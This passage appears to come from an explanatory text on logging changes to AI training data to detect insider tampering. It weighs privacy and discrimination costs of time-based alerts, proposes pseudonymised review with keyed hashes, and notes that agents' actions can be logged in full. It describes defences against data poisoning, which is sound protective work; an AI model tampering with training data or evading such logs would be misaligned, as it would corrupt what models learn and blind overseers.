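A log of dataset changes is much narrower than a record of every keystroke. It contains only actions on the company's own data, and the employer can easily explain why it needs each field. A system that also collected an employee's e-mails, web visits and chat messages to improve its baseline of their normal behaviour would be closer to keystroke logging.

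### The case for monitoring and the objections to it

Monitoring is easiest to justify for people and programs that can change what a model learns, because a log of their changes may be the only evidence of tampering. Logs can also clear the innocent. If someone steals an employee's password, the connection records may show that the employee wasn't responsible. At ByteDance, better records of who changed what during the disputed months of 2024 would have helped either Tian or his accusers.

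Staff who have done nothing wrong still have reasons to object. A record of edits shows who works slowly, starts late or takes long breaks, and a manager may be tempted to use it in a pay review. In a survey that the ICO published with its guidance, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive. The survey covered monitoring in general, and a log limited to training data might worry people less.

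Time-based alerts also affect people unequally. Suppose Marta looks after her children in the afternoon and makes half of her 200 monthly edits after 20:00, while Anna makes 2% of hers then:

Marta: 200 × 50% = 100 alerts
Anna: 200 × 2% = 4 alerts

A company-wide rule flags Marta 25 times as often, although nothing suggests she is more likely to tamper with the data. Parents, disabled people who schedule work around their symptoms, and Muslims who change their hours during Ramadan could all face more questions. If an employer can't justify such a difference, it may be indirect discrimination.

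Individual baselines solve Marta's problem only while her hours stay the same. With the formula and the threshold of 8 bits used earlier, a person with 1,000 past edits triggers about four alerts in each hour of the day she has never worked before. If she moves to a night shift with eight such hours, she will trigger about 32 alerts, and her explanation might reveal a separation or an illness to the reviewer. The company could avoid most of these alerts by letting staff register a change of hours in advance without giving a reason.

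Monitoring may also change how people work. An annotator who has to explain every unusual correction may stop correcting other people's mistakes, which could leave more wrong labels in the data than an attacker would have added. Others may save their edits for office hours or borrow a colleague's login, making the log less reliable. It is unclear how often this happens with training data. A company could watch for it by comparing the number of voluntary corrections before and after it introduces an alert.

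### Reviewing alerts without names

One safeguard is to hide the person's name during the first review. The reviewer sees the old and new labels, the ticket and the reason for the alert, with a code in place of a username such as "anna.k". The reviewer can close many alerts without knowing who made the change, for example when the ticket lists 40 corrections and the file contains exactly those 40.

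The code has to be hard to reverse. If the company used an ordinary hash of the account name, a reviewer could hash all 50 names and see which one matched. A keyed hash prevents this:

code = HMAC(secret key, "anna.k")

HMAC is a standard way of combining a hash with a secret key. Someone outside the review team, such as the data protection officer, keeps the key. Anna's code stays the same, so the program can still compare her edits with her past ones. If the reviewer can't explain a change, he asks the key holder for the name, and the system records the request and the reason. Ben must not be able to read the key, or he could find out whether anyone is investigating him.

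Logs that replace names with codes are still personal data under the GDPR, because the company can reverse the code. The codes also protect people less in a small team, where everyone may know who edits the archive on Sunday evenings. Using codes should not slow down the response to an emergency. Software can suspend a coded account's write access at once, and nobody needs to identify the account holder until a person has looked at the data.

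Written limits on how the log is used matter as much as the code. The company could promise in its staff policy, or in a works council agreement, that managers won't see the log and that nobody will use it to assess performance. It could also give staff the right to see and correct what a reviewer has written about them. Anna, for example, might point out that the 900 replacements in the record came from a bulk-edit button her supervisor told her to press.

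AI agents have no privacy rights under these laws, so a company can record everything they do. But the instructions that people give them are often personal data. If Anna asks an agent to finish her labels because she has a hospital appointment, the agent's log may record the appointment. The company could keep the instructions in a separate file that reviewers open only when they need to explain an agent's edits.
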